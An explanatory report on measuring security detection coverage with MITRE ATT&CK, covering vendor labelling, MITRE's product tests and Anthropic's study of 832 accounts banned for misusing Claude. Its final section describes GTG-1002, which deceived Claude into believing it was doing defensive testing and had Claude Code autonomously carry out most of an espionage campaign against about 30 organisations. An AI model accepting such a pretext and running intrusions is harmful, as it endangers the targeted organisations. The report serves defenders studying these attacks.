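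The reasons are plausible, but the researchers inferred them from MITRE's text, and the vendors may have had others. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* also goes too far in calling many techniques "unrealizable as detection rules". The commercial products together covered 138 techniques and Sigma covered 151, so Sigma must have had rules, though perhaps not good ones, for at least 13 of the 53 the products missed. MITRE has since replaced the detection advice the researchers read, so some entries they found vague may now be clearer.

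A team can leave out techniques that its product cannot observe, but this changes the percentage too. Splunk covered 100 of 191 techniques, or 52%. Without the 53 techniques that no commercial product covered, it covered 100 of 138, or 72%. Anyone comparing two percentages needs to know which techniques each team counted.

### One command, two labels

Virkud and colleagues also checked whether vendors labelled their rules consistently. They searched rule descriptions for the names of malware, attacker groups, campaigns and software flaws, and found 37 threats that at least two of the commercial products mentioned. For 19 of the 37, no two products shared a technique label. The labels matched perfectly for only one threat. Across all the threats, the products agreed on 37 of 296 labels, or 12.5%.

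These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement. The three products used 14 technique labels in their rules for the hacking group FIN7, and no label appeared in more than one product. But FIN7 does many things, and if one vendor writes a rule for its phishing emails and another for how it steals passwords, the labels should differ. Virkud and colleagues acknowledge this, and their better evidence comes from rules that match the same activity.

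The clearest case involves `nslookup`, a Windows utility that looks up information about domain names. Attackers can hide messages in these lookups, which most networks allow. Elastic and Splunk each had a rule for `nslookup` commands that look up a particular type of record.

| | Elastic's rule | Splunk's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Options it looks for | `-querytype`, `-qt`, `-q`, `-type` | The same four, plus `-retry` |
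| Technique label | Application Layer Protocol (T1071) | Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol (T1048) |
| Tactic label | Command and Control | Exfiltration |

Suppose a company uses both products, and malware on one of its laptops runs `nslookup -querytype=txt` on a domain the attacker owns. Both products raise an alert. An analyst who reads Elastic's label will think the malware is contacting the attacker for instructions, and may look for other computers that have contacted the same domain. An analyst who reads Splunk's label will think the malware is stealing data, and may start working out which customers to warn. Both labels are reasonable, because lookups can carry instructions in and data out, and an analyst cannot tell from the command alone which is happening.

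If the company then dropped Elastic and kept Splunk, its heat map would lose a rule under Command and Control, but its defences against this use of `nslookup` would barely change.

ATT&CK's technique descriptions are sometimes so similar that it is hard to choose a label for a rule. A flaw in pkexec, a Linux utility, let ordinary users gain administrator privileges. Carbon Black labelled its rule for the flaw Abuse Elevation Control Mechanism, while Elastic and Splunk used Exploitation for Privilege Escalation. Virkud and colleagues found MITRE's two descriptions hard to tell apart and thought both fitted. Labels can also be inconsistent within one company. Carbon Black had a narrow and a broad rule for the same behaviour by the NotPetya malware. Every event that triggered the narrow rule would also trigger the broad one, but only the broad rule was labelled OS Credential Dumping.

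This is a problem for ATT&CK as a shared vocabulary, particularly when software compares the labels. If the company groups its alerts by technique, one `nslookup` command will look like two different steps of an attack. An analyst who searches for every alert labelled T1048 will miss Elastic's.

People who label a finished incident should do better than this, because they can see what happened before and after the command. People who write detection rules have to choose a label before there is an incident to examine. The study therefore doesn't measure how often two analysts would disagree about the same investigation. Virkud and colleagues suggest that software could use the surrounding activity to choose the label when an alert goes off. Until products do this, analysts should treat the label on an automatic alert as a first guess.

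Virkud and colleagues discussed their findings with MITRE staff, who said that evaluations should examine in detail what a product detects instead of relying on coverage. One staff member argued that inconsistent labels might therefore not be a problem, and that the variety could even be good. The researchers agreed that the inconsistency was unlikely to trouble experienced professionals who use ATT&CK to explain an attack, but they objected to adding the labels up into a score, because it is then unclear what covering a technique means.

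They are right about scores but may concede too much about explanation. Their `nslookup` example shows how a label could mislead an analyst about what the attacker wants. A new analyst might not consider both possibilities, though an experienced one probably would.

### "90% secure"

Virkud and colleagues also spoke to staff at a company that assesses its customers' cyber risk. The staff said these customers often chose security products by their advertised ATT&CK coverage and took 90% coverage to mean they were "90% secure". Many vendors advertise such figures. A 2020 survey that the researchers cite found that 57% of security professionals used ATT&CK to judge the products they had deployed.

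In v20 of ATT&CK, a company with rules for 204 of the 227 techniques has 90% coverage, but that percentage doesn't measure the share of attacks it will stop. Attackers may prefer some of the 23 uncovered techniques, or use a covered technique in a way that its rule does not match. On the other hand, an intrusion usually involves several techniques, and noticing one of them early may be enough to stop it. A company with 50% coverage and well-chosen rules could catch more intrusions than one with 90%. Virkud and colleagues did not run attacks against the products, so their results do not show how coverage relates to the number of attacks caught.

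A rule can also stop working without changing the coverage percentage. *Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security vendor Conifers examined 14,652 detections and found that 47% needed fixing. Some no longer received the logs they depended on, but coverage dashboards still showed them as deployed. Conifers has a commercial reason to find problems, and a detection that needs fixing may still work to some extent. Even so, a team that has not tested its rules recently can't assume that every rule counted as coverage still works.

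Vendors still sell improvements in the coverage percentage. In the same month, Help Net Security's *UltraViolet Cyber Equinox measures detection coverage against MITRE frameworks* (2026) announced a service that finds missing rules for ATT&CK and ATLAS. In one customer trial, UltraViolet Cyber identified a way to raise coverage from 59 of 222 techniques (27%) to 136 (61%). The company says it checks whether each rule can fire on the customer's data, and that the improvement did not increase the number of alerts. Those checks make the figure more credible than a count of labels. However, a technique still counts as covered even if the rules detect only one way of carrying it out.

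### Counting the ways to carry out a technique

Detection specialists had already pointed out this weakness. SpecterOps' *Why a Single Test Case is Insufficient* (2024) follows a comparison of five tools that attackers can use to find out who is logged on to which computers. The tools get the same result in different ways.

MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense released a tool for measuring this, the Detection Coverage Calculator, in September 2026. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) introduces the tool, which the Center developed with CrowdStrike, Microsoft, Lloyds Banking Group and others. The calculator divides each technique into implementations, which are behaviourally distinct ways of carrying it out. Two attackers who create scheduled tasks with the same command but different task names use the same implementation. An attacker who creates the task by editing the registry, the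 database where Windows keeps its settings, uses a different one. Implementation coverage is the share of a technique's known implementations that a team's rules can detect.

Feffer gives the example of a team that detects two of a technique's eight implementations. The table below applies this example to two organisations that both show Scheduled Task (T1053.005) as green. Feffer mentions the `schtasks` command, PowerShell, XML files and direct changes to the registry. The other entries fill out an illustrative list of eight, and MITRE's catalogue may divide the technique differently.

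| Way of creating or changing a task | Organisation A | Organisation B |
|---|---|---|
| `schtasks` with the details typed in | Detects | Detects |
| `schtasks` with the details in an XML file | Detects | Detects |
| PowerShell | Misses | Detects |
| A Windows programming interface | Misses | Detects |
| Windows Management Instrumentation, a remote-administration service | Misses | Detects |
| Changing an existing task through Task Scheduler | Misses | Detects |
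| Creating a task directly in the registry | Misses | Misses |
| Changing an existing task directly in the registry | Misses | Misses |
| **Implementation coverage** | **2/8 (25%)** | **6/8 (75%)** |

Organisation A's rule looks for `schtasks` and `/create` in the commands people run. An attacker can avoid it by creating the task with PowerShell. Organisation B relies on the records Windows keeps when its Task Scheduler service registers or updates a task. These records appear whichever tool the attacker uses, unless the attacker bypasses the service and edits the registry.

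The calculator also scores the signals behind each rule for robustness (how hard it is for an attacker to avoid or alter them) and precision (how well they separate attacks from normal activity).

The Center's work on robustness builds on the Pyramid of Pain, a ranking of the traces attackers leave by how hard they are to change. Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Summiting the Pyramid v3.0.0* (2025), an earlier version of the method, had five levels. For scheduled tasks, they might look like this:

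| Level | What the signal depends on | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Something the attacker can change at will | The task name "mysc" |
| 2 | A tool the attacker brought | Text that a particular hacking tool puts in every task |
| 3 | A tool already on the computer | The use of `schtasks` |
| 4 | Something that some implementations cannot avoid | The record that Task Scheduler makes of a new task |
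| 5 | Something that the whole technique depends on | A change to the part of the registry where Windows stores tasks |

The same version also rated where the data came from. Records from the kernel, the core of the operating system, are generally harder for an attacker to tamper with than records from an ordinary application.

A rule at level 5 could detect all eight implementations, but it would probably have poor precision, because it would also raise an alert whenever browsers, printers and backup programs create or change scheduled tasks. Organisation B has the same problem to a lesser degree. It could raise an alert only when a new task runs a program from a folder that any user can write to, such as `C:\Users\Public`. This would reduce false alarms, but an attacker could avoid the rule by putting the program somewhere else. Reporting the three results separately shows this trade-off.

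To score a rule, the calculator reads it in Sigma's format and extracts its conditions, the log fields they use and its ATT&CK labels. It then relies on three sets of reference data:

- A catalogue lists the implementations of each technique and what each has to do on the computer, such as starting a program or changing a registry key.
- A set of mappings connects those actions to the log fields that record them.
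- A scoring dictionary gives each log source and field a standard value for robustness and precision.

Organisation A's rule relies on a field that holds the text of each command. The mappings connect this field to program starts, and the catalogue shows which implementations start `schtasks`. The rule therefore counts as covering two of the eight implementations. Its robustness would be limited because an attacker has a lot of control over the text of a command.

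### How far to trust the new measure

The calculator addresses the problem that one rule can turn a whole technique green, but its denominator still depends on which methods MITRE chose to catalogue. MITRE built the catalogue from the procedures in ATT&CK and from Atomic Red Team, a public library of small tests that imitate attacks. Both contain only known methods. If an attacker finds a ninth way to create a scheduled task, an organisation that detected all eight still scores 8/8 until MITRE adds the ninth. Its score then falls to 8/9 even though its rules haven't changed.

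Virkud and colleagues anticipated this problem two years earlier. They considered measuring coverage by procedure instead of by technique, but pointed out that ATT&CK's list of procedures is deliberately incomplete. Atomic Red Team helps fill the gaps because its library can include a test before any victim has reported the method, but the combined list is still only a sample.

MITRE also used a language model to turn the source material into implementations. This made a large catalogue practical, but the number of implementations depends on which differences the model treats as significant. In the example above, using `schtasks` with an XML file counts as a separate implementation. If the model had merged it with the first row, Organisation A's coverage would be 1/7, or 14% instead of 25%, and Organisation B's would be 5/7, or 71% instead of 75%. Feffer reports no error rate for the model's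 divisions. MITRE could check them by asking several detection engineers to divide the same techniques into implementations independently and comparing their lists with the model's.

The fraction also gives every implementation equal weight. If nearly all the attackers that Organisation A faces use `schtasks`, a score of two out of eight may understate how useful its coverage is, though teams also have to consider how easily those attackers could switch. Precision is even harder to standardise. A company whose administrators never use `schtasks` can treat every use as suspicious, but one that runs it in hundreds of maintenance scripts can't. As Virkud and colleagues observe, a rule's performance depends on where it runs, so a standard value for a log field can only be a starting point.

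The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test* reports a trial of 144 Sigma rules that use Windows security logs. It concludes that ATT&CK labels alone are not enough to judge the depth or quality of a team's coverage. This agrees with Virkud and colleagues, who used different rules and methods. The trial does not establish that organisations with higher scores on the new measure catch more attacks. Testing that would require attacking several organisations, preferably with some methods that are not in the catalogue.

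Feffer describes a tool that reads rule files, so a rule that no longer receives any data would presumably count the same as one that works. The log mappings cover Windows security events and Sysmon, a free Microsoft tool that records activity on a computer in more detail. For most ATLAS techniques, coverage is still a count of labels. The mappings would be little help, for example, to a team trying to detect prompt injection against an email assistant, because the evidence is likely to be in the assistant's own record of prompts and actions.

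### Finding missing logs

Ordinary technique coverage is still a good way to find activity that a team is not recording. Suppose a company has moved its email to a cloud service, and its heat map is white for most of the techniques that attackers use against cloud accounts. The team investigates and finds that nobody arranged for the cloud provider's login records to reach the monitoring system. No detection rule could have worked without those records. A rough map is enough for this purpose, because it only has to prompt somebody to check.

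The Western Australian government's security operations centre (WA SOC) uses ATT&CK similarly. Its *Baseline for Detection Coverage (MITRE ATT&CK)* is a checklist for high-level self-assessment that lists the types of data organisations should collect and analyse first, including data about user accounts.

A log source may not record the fields that a detection rule searches. An article from the training organisation SANS describes an analyst who searched a company's web proxy logs for file hashes, which are a kind of fingerprint for files. The proxy, which handles the staff's web traffic, did not record hashes, so the search ran normally but could never have found anything. A heat map would not reveal this mistake either, so a team should check that each rule's fields exist in its own logs.

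Collecting every log would be expensive, and many of the logs would be useless. For techniques that look much like normal activity, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) set out to find the smallest set of logs that still supports good detection. It scores each log source on six points. Three describe the source: how detailed it is, how much data it produces and how quickly the data arrive. The other three depend on the technique: how hard the signal is to evade, how many implementations it reveals and how much it helps an analyst judge intent. The Center treats cost separately because it varies so much between organisations. It asks teams that try the method to track their false alarms, workload and missed detections, which are better tests of a detection programme than the number of techniques marked as covered.

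Before buying a product to fill a white box, a team should also check whether it already has a suitable rule under another label. Elastic's `nslookup` rule could raise an alert when somebody used `nslookup` to steal data, but a company that used only that rule would see only white boxes under Exfiltration.

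## Product tests: ATT&CK Evaluations and claims of 100%

Counting labelled rules does not show whether any of them would work during an attack, but MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations come closer. A vendor installs its security product on a set of computers, then MITRE's staff attack those computers and record what the product reports. Vendors choose whether to take part, and MITRE publishes all the results. The tests began in 2018 and take place about once a year.

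### How a round works

Each round imitates one or more real attacker groups. Trifiletti describes the preparation in *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*. Analysts choose a group and work out its methods from public reports and malware samples. A second team builds the tools and the attack, which runs from start to finish on a simulated company network. A third team checks what traces each action leaves and what a product should be able to detect.

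Vendors install their products on this network in advance. In the detection test, MITRE carries out the whole attack without letting the products stop it. In the protection test, which MITRE added later, the products can block the attack, and MITRE records how far it gets.

MITRE divides an attack into steps and substeps, labels each substep with an ATT&CK technique, and categorizes the product's response to it. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains the categories used in the 2022 round. The table illustrates them with invented examples of responses to an attacker creating a scheduled task.

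| Category | What the analyst gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | No record of the task |
| Telemetry | A record but no alarm | A log entry showing that `schtasks` ran |
| General | An alarm without an explanation | "Suspicious activity" |
| Tactic | An alarm that gives the attacker's aim | "Persistence" |
| Technique | An alarm that gives the aim and the method | "Persistence: Scheduled Task" |

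MITRE also marks detections that came late or appeared only after the vendor changed the product's settings during the test. It does not score or rank the products. Anyone who wants a percentage has to decide what to count, and vendors usually make that decision for their own advertisements.

### From 174 substeps to 100%

The third round simulated attacks by Carbanak and FIN7, two criminal groups. SentinelOne's *MITRE ATT&CK Framework (Engenuity)* describes the Carbanak attack, in which the intruder had to break into an HR manager's computer, move quietly through the network, find payment data and copy it out. The two attacks had 10 steps each and 174 substeps in total.

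CrowdStrike (2021) announced its results on 20 April. The headline of a CrowdStrike blog post claimed "100% Detection Coverage" in all 20 steps. Shen and colleagues compared this with MITRE's data and found that the product had no record of 22 substeps. It recorded the other 152 but raised no alarm for 88 of them. At least four percentages can therefore describe the same performance:

| What to count | Result | Percentage |
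|---|---|---|
| Steps with at least one alarm, according to CrowdStrike | 20 of 20 | 100% |
| Substeps with at least a record | 152 of 174 | 87% |
| Recorded substeps with an alarm | 64 of 152 | 42% |
| All substeps with an alarm | 64 of 174 | 37% |

Elsewhere in their analysis, Shen and colleagues report that 46.2% of recorded substeps had an alarm. This does not match these counts, but the difference is too small to affect the argument.

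CrowdStrike's post says that the product gave useful alerts on each of the 20 steps. This can be true even though the product raised no alarm for most of the substeps, because a step had nearly nine substeps on average and a single alarm was enough to count the whole step as detected. Shen and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they write that claims like CrowdStrike's contradict MITRE's results. But a buyer who read only the headline would probably think that the product had caught everything the attacker did.

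The 37% figure can also mislead, because some actions, such as running the `ipconfig` command, are so ordinary that a company may want only a record of them. *MITRE ATT&CK Evals*, by the technology research and advisory firm Forrester, gives the example of File and Directory Discovery, in which an attacker looks through folders.

Other vendors counted differently. SentinelOne advertised "100% visibility" in the same round, which includes substeps the product recorded without raising an alarm. Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025) reports that after the 2023 round Palo Alto Networks claimed the only perfect score, while CrowdStrike and Microsoft also claimed 100% by counting records without alarms as detections.

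Virkud and colleagues found at least 19 security vendors that used ATT&CK in advertisements, and 12 of them cited their performance in ATT&CK Evaluations. MITRE's guidelines recommended looking at the details of individual detections, but the advertisements gave overall figures.

### Whether the detections connect

Shen and colleagues also object to giving every substep equal weight. In the 2022 round, which imitated the groups Wizard Spider and Sandworm, a Word document downloaded a malicious file, `adb.dll`. The Windows program `rundll32.exe` then loaded this file, which carried out the next part of the attack. A product that missed the loading of `adb.dll` would have had records from before and after it but nothing to connect them. Missing another substep, in which Word loaded a file called `VBDUI.DLL`, would not have broken the connection between records. A percentage score still counts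 each as one substep out of 109.

To account for this, the researchers drew the attack as a graph. They linked two substeps if the first started the program that carried out the second, or wrote a file that the second read. For each product, they kept only the substeps it had recorded and counted how many separate pieces remained. The attack involved six computers, so a complete record should form six pieces, or five if the product did not support Linux. Twenty-five of the 30 products passed this check. Cisco's records formed 10 pieces and Rapid7's formed 13.

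Most products had therefore collected enough data for someone to reconstruct the attack. But the researchers made the connections themselves, so the result does not show that the products made them too. The protection tests suggest that some did not. In one test, 19 of 22 products had blocked the attack by the time Word had downloaded and run malicious files. Two others blocked it later and one never did, although all three had recorded a connected chain of events in the detection test.

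Shen and colleagues found more support for their argument in four protection tests that MITRE had made by splitting one longer attack. Products blocked three of these fragments less often than the attacks in the first two protection tests. Only 12 of 22 products blocked the shortest fragment, in which the attacker copied the contents of a disk and the registry. The researchers concluded that products need evidence from several connected steps before they block an attack. This is plausible, but the researchers also say that the fragments used stealthier methods, which could explain the lower blocking rate. A fairer test would run the same actions both separately and as one attack.

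### Why the rounds are hard to compare

MITRE has changed its categories for alarms. In 2018, it could classify an alarm as Indicator of Compromise, Enrichment, General Behavior or Specific Behavior. By 2022, the categories were General, Tactic and Technique, and MITRE had not explained how the old categories matched the new ones.

MITRE also changed how it counted detections. In the Carbanak and FIN7 round, one substep could produce several detections, and the 29 products had 7,350 in total, an average of 253 each for 174 substeps. The article *EDR und XDR* in the German trade magazine IT-Administrator points out that dividing detections by substeps could give more than 100%. In 2022 MITRE counted only the most informative detection for each substep.

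A change of attacker can affect results even more. Every product recorded the technique Archive Collected Data in the Carbanak and FIN7 round, but only one of 30 recorded it in 2022. This was not part of a general decline, since most products recorded a larger share of substeps overall in 2022. Shen and colleagues attributed the difference to the procedures used and suggested counting implementations instead of techniques, as MITRE's new calculator does.

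Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, also warned against comparing results from year to year, saying that each test differs greatly from the one before (Infosecurity Magazine, *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test*, 2025).

### The 2025 round

The latest published results are from December 2025. MITRE (2025) imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group that tricks employees and exploits cloud services, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state-sponsored espionage group. This round was the first with an attack inside a cloud service and the first to include Reconnaissance, the tactic of gathering information about a target. The participants were Acronis, AhnLab, CrowdStrike, Cyberani, Cybereason, Cynet, ESET, Sophos, Trend Micro, WatchGuard and WithSecure.

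MITRE has also counted false alarms since 2024, when it began mixing harmless activity into the attacks. CyberScoop reported that some products in that round had higher false-positive rates than detection rates. The 2025 round added a protection test made up entirely of harmless activity. According to Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos blocked some of it. MITRE dropped another protection test, which involved changes to a login system, because it was too hard to tell an attacker's changes from an administrator's.

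Several vendors again advertised 100%. CrowdStrike claimed full detection with no false alarms. Sophos claimed it detected all 90 substeps, 86 of them at the Technique level. Trend Micro's *Trend Vision One™ Stacks Up Against Scattered Spider and Mustang Panda* (2025) claimed 100% after configuration changes. These products would create different amounts of work for analysts. Forrester found that Sophos and Trend Micro raised hundreds of alerts, though some may have been hidden from users by default. CrowdStrike raised only a handful in each scenario because it grouped related alerts into cases.

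IT-Administrator recounted the results more strictly, including only detections in the top two categories, Tactic and Technique, and excluding any that had needed a change of settings. Three products still detected 89 or 90 of the 90 substeps, without a false alarm. The median was 33, or 37%, and the weakest product detected 10. One product detected 23 of the 28 substeps in the Mustang Panda attack but none of the 62 in the Scattered Spider attack, which relied more on cloud services. An overall percentage would hide this difference, which would matter to a company that keeps most of its data in the cloud.

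Techzine put the 2025 average at almost 100%, without explaining how it reached that figure, and took it as a sign that the test had become too easy. But IT-Administrator's count showed wide differences between the products.

### Why large vendors left

About 30 vendors took part in ATT&CK Evaluations in both 2022 and 2023, but only 19 did in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft withdrew in June 2025. Selvaraj (2025), in *Microsoft’s participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations*, said the company wanted to focus on its Secure Future Initiative and new products. In September, SentinelOne (2025) and Palo Alto Networks also said they were withdrawing to concentrate on other work. Palo Alto Networks used its withdrawal statement to advertise its 100% results from the two previous rounds.

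Clancy accepted that the tests took a lot of vendors' time. He said that MITRE tried to make each round harder than the last and that "sometimes, we don't get the balance quite right". An annual forum where vendors helped set the test's aims had lapsed, and he planned to bring it back for 2026. Igal Gofman, an engineering director at CrowdStrike, called the tests "vendor theater" and said that companies spent heavily on them for publicity, although his own company took part that year.

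Outsiders cannot tell whether these companies also expected poor results. A missing result is not evidence that a product is bad, so a buyer who required a 2025 result would rule out much of the market for no good reason. IT-Administrator suggests asking instead whether a vendor has taken part in any independent test in the past three years.

In February, MITRE set up an advisory council to support ATT&CK over the long term (MITRE, 2026). Poireault (2026), in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*, reports that CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Sophos, Fortinet and Broadcom are taking part in PIVOT, a rival to MITRE's product tests run by the British company SE Labs. PIVOT follows each attack to its end to distinguish products that stop an intruder from those that only raise an alarm. SE Labs expects to publish the results in January 2027.

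### What a pass shows about an unknown attacker

Passing one of MITRE's tests shows that a product's sensors, logs and rules worked together against a realistic attack, which an ATT&CK label on a rule does not show.

Vendors can prepare for the tests, because MITRE names the attacker group months in advance and ATT&CK lists the group's known techniques. Techzine and IT-Administrator both call this an open-book test. That is a little unfair. Lex Crumpton, who leads the tests at MITRE, said in Dark Reading's *MITRE's Latest ATT&CK Simulations Tackle Cloud Defenses* that vendors receive a list of possible techniques but do not know which ones MITRE will use. Even so, vendors can adjust their products to that list, sometimes with settings that no customer would want.

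An unknown attacker may carry out a known technique by a method that a product test didn't include. Help Net Security's *338 million attack simulations reveal the state of enterprise defense* (2026) describes attacks that the security company Picus simulated with Mimikatz, a well-known password-stealing tool. Defences blocked 94% of attempts to read passwords from the memory of LSASS, the Windows login process, but only 3% of attempts to read them from the registry. ATT&CK lists both methods under one technique, OS Credential Dumping. Picus has a commercial interest in finding gaps, but the difference is very large. A product that passed a test using only the LSASS method could still miss the registry method.

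A pass is therefore good evidence about attackers who use the same methods as the group in the test, which is useful because many groups share tools and techniques. It is much weaker evidence about attackers who use different methods, and neither MITRE nor Shen and colleagues have measured how much weaker. MITRE could measure this by following the announced attack with a second one, based on a group it had not named, without letting vendors change their settings in between. The 2024 protection test did part of this. According to CyberScoop, it used malicious activity that the vendors had not seen before, but they could change their settings after the detection test.

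A failure is easier to interpret than a success, because a product that missed a substep after its vendor had months to prepare would probably miss the same action from an attacker who gave no warning. A buyer can look up these misses in MITRE's published results and try the same actions on its own network, with the product set up the way the buyer intends to run it.

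## Labelling a year of AI-assisted attacks: Anthropic's 832 accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic had records of what these users had asked its Claude models to do before the bans, and it used ATT&CK to find out what the users had in common. MITRE's product tests, by contrast, begin with an attack whose every step the testers already know.

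Anthropic banned more than 832 accounts, but the researchers kept only those with enough detail to label. For each account, Anthropic summarized the activity, picked out the attacker's actions from the summary and matched them to ATT&CK v18, then the current version. This produced 13,873 observations across all 14 tactics. Guru and colleagues count 482 different techniques, but many of these must be sub-techniques, since even v19 had only 299 techniques in its Enterprise and Mobile matrices together.

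### What the labels made possible

The labels turned 832 separate stories into something the researchers could count.

| What people wanted Claude's help with | ATT&CK label | Share of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing tools for an attack | Develop Capabilities | 69% |
| Writing malware, the main kind of tool | Malware (a sub-technique of the above) | 67% |
| Making files or code harder to recognise | Obfuscated Files or Information | 65% |
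| Collecting data from a computer | Data from Local System | 56% |
| Interfering with security tools | Impair Defenses | 55% |
| Moving from one computer to others in a network | Lateral Movement (a tactic) | 6.5% |

Most of these people wanted help with preparation. Anthropic sees only what people ask Claude to do, so the low figure for lateral movement does not mean that attackers rarely move through networks. Some may have done that step by hand or with another company's model, and Anthropic may have banned others before they got that far.

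The labels also allowed a comparison over time. Between the first and second six months, account discovery (finding out which user accounts exist on a system) rose by 8.9% and automated exfiltration by 6.2%, while phishing fell by 8.6% and Develop Capabilities by 12%. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves, so the variety of requests stayed about the same, but somewhat more of them concerned networks that people had already entered.

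Anthropic labelled both halves with the same version of ATT&CK, so the change between them cannot be due to revisions in ATT&CK. Next year's comparison will be harder because v19 no longer has Defense Evasion, the most common tactic in the study (84% of accounts), or the old Impair Defenses technique. Anthropic will have to relabel its old observations or compare only the parts of the matrix that stayed the same.

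Anthropic gave 11 months of data to the American telecoms company Verizon for its 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual survey of security incidents, and added a twelfth month for its own study. Readers who label their own incidents with ATT&CK can compare them with Anthropic's figures without seeing anyone's conversations with Claude.

Guru and colleagues report that all 13,873 observations fitted ATT&CK, but this is weak evidence that the catalogue is nearly complete, because their method almost guaranteed that result. They looked for tactics, techniques and procedures in the summaries, so an action with no place in ATT&CK was unlikely to be recorded as an observation. They also give no figure for how often two people would choose the same labels for one summary. Vendors label similar detection rules differently, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

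### A risk score that adds instead of multiplying

Anthropic devised the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES) to rank the accounts on a scale from 0 to 100. The score combines the threat the user poses, the model's contribution to the harm they asked for, and the actual or potential impact.

Security teams often estimate risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and impact, so if any of the three is zero, the risk is zero. That makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, since an attacker with no weakness to exploit will fail. Anthropic instead wanted to decide which cases deserved attention, and for this Guru and colleagues preferred addition. They note that multiplication would hide cases such as a novice who accidentally creates a dangerous program while experimenting, or a criminal who has built working malware but has no known victim.

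The table applies both methods to these examples and adds a third case. The numbers are invented, with each component scored out of 10.

| Case | Threat | Model's contribution | Impact | Added (out of 30) | Multiplied (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice with an accidental, dangerous program | 0 | 9 | 6 | 15 | 0 |
| Criminal with malware but no known victim | 8 | 8 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Thief who got some help with a minor theft | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 125 |

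Addition keeps the first two cases from being overlooked, and Anthropic would certainly want to know about them. But it also gives the novice and the thief the same total, although one may need a warning and the other a criminal investigation. An ARiES score is therefore useful for choosing which files to open first, but it is not a probability of harm, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that it does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

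The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is making attackers more dangerous, though they accept that better detection may have contributed. Anthropic chose the sample, wrote the summaries and designed the score, so scores could also have risen without any change in behaviour if its investigators became better at documenting what people did inside a victim's network.

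Anthropic has mixed incentives. It sells AI to defenders and urges them to use more of it, but it also published evidence that criminals misuse its product. A simple check would be to have outside analysts rewrite the summaries and rescore the accounts, using a random sample of the raw records with the dates removed.

### Why counting techniques says little about risk

In Anthropic's data, attackers who used more techniques tended to have higher risk scores, but the correlation was weak (r = 0.27). Differences in the number of techniques account for about 7% of the variation in scores (r² ≈ 0.07).

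Skill made little difference to how many techniques people used. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20. Knowing which product someone used did not help to identify dangerous users, since 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent, and people who used only the ordinary chatbot had similar scores.

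What people did with Claude was more informative. The 54 accounts that used it for lateral movement scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Stealing stored passwords and controlling other computers remotely were also much more common among the highest-scoring accounts. Phishing emails and attempts to evade detection were about as common among the highest-scoring accounts as among the lowest.

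Part of this result may come from how the score is calculated. Guru and colleagues write that lateral movement and password theft are among the activities with the highest risk weights. If those weights feed into an account's total, accounts with lateral movement will score higher by design. The researchers dealt with the same problem for technical skill by removing it from the score and recalculating, which left the top six accounts in the same order. Recalculating without lateral movement would show how much of the ten-point difference remains.

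Lateral movement alone would also be a poor filter. At least a third of the 832 accounts, or more than 270, scored medium risk or higher. Only 54 used Claude for lateral movement, so at least four in five of the riskier accounts did not.

These results cast doubt on the number of techniques as a measure of danger, but much less on ATT&CK's vocabulary. The researchers needed its labels to see that lateral movement was more informative than the total number of techniques.

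### GTG-1002: thirty techniques and a score of 100

One account holder, a group Anthropic called GTG-1002, had the maximum score. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that the group, which it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations. The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reported that the targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and that some of the attempts succeeded.

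The attackers persuaded Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a cybersecurity firm and divided the work into separate tasks. They connected Claude to ordinary security-testing tools, which it could run by itself. According to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently. People stepped in at a few points, for example to approve the removal of stolen data.

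Guru and colleagues found 30 techniques across 13 tactics in this campaign. That is well above the median of 16 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts had about as many, and several low-risk accounts had more than 30.

MITRE has also labelled the campaign. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes it in phases, starting with the choice of targets. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques in alphabetical order. The table below puts eight of them in a plausible sequence.

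| Action | MITRE's label | What a later action needed from it |
|---|---|---|
| Scan an organisation's systems for weaknesses | Vulnerability Scanning (T1595.002) | A flaw to exploit |
| Write a program that exploits the flaw | Exploits (T1587.004) | A way in |
| Use it on an internet-facing application | Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190) | Access to internal systems |
| Take login credentials from stored files | Credentials In Files (T1552.001) | Logins to try elsewhere |
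| Try the credentials on other devices | Local Accounts (T1078.003) | Access to more systems |
| Search internal databases | Databases (T1213.006) | Data worth stealing |
| Gather and organise the data | Local Data Staging (T1074.001) | A report for the attackers to approve |
| Send the data out | Exfiltration Over Web Service (T1567) | Nothing further |

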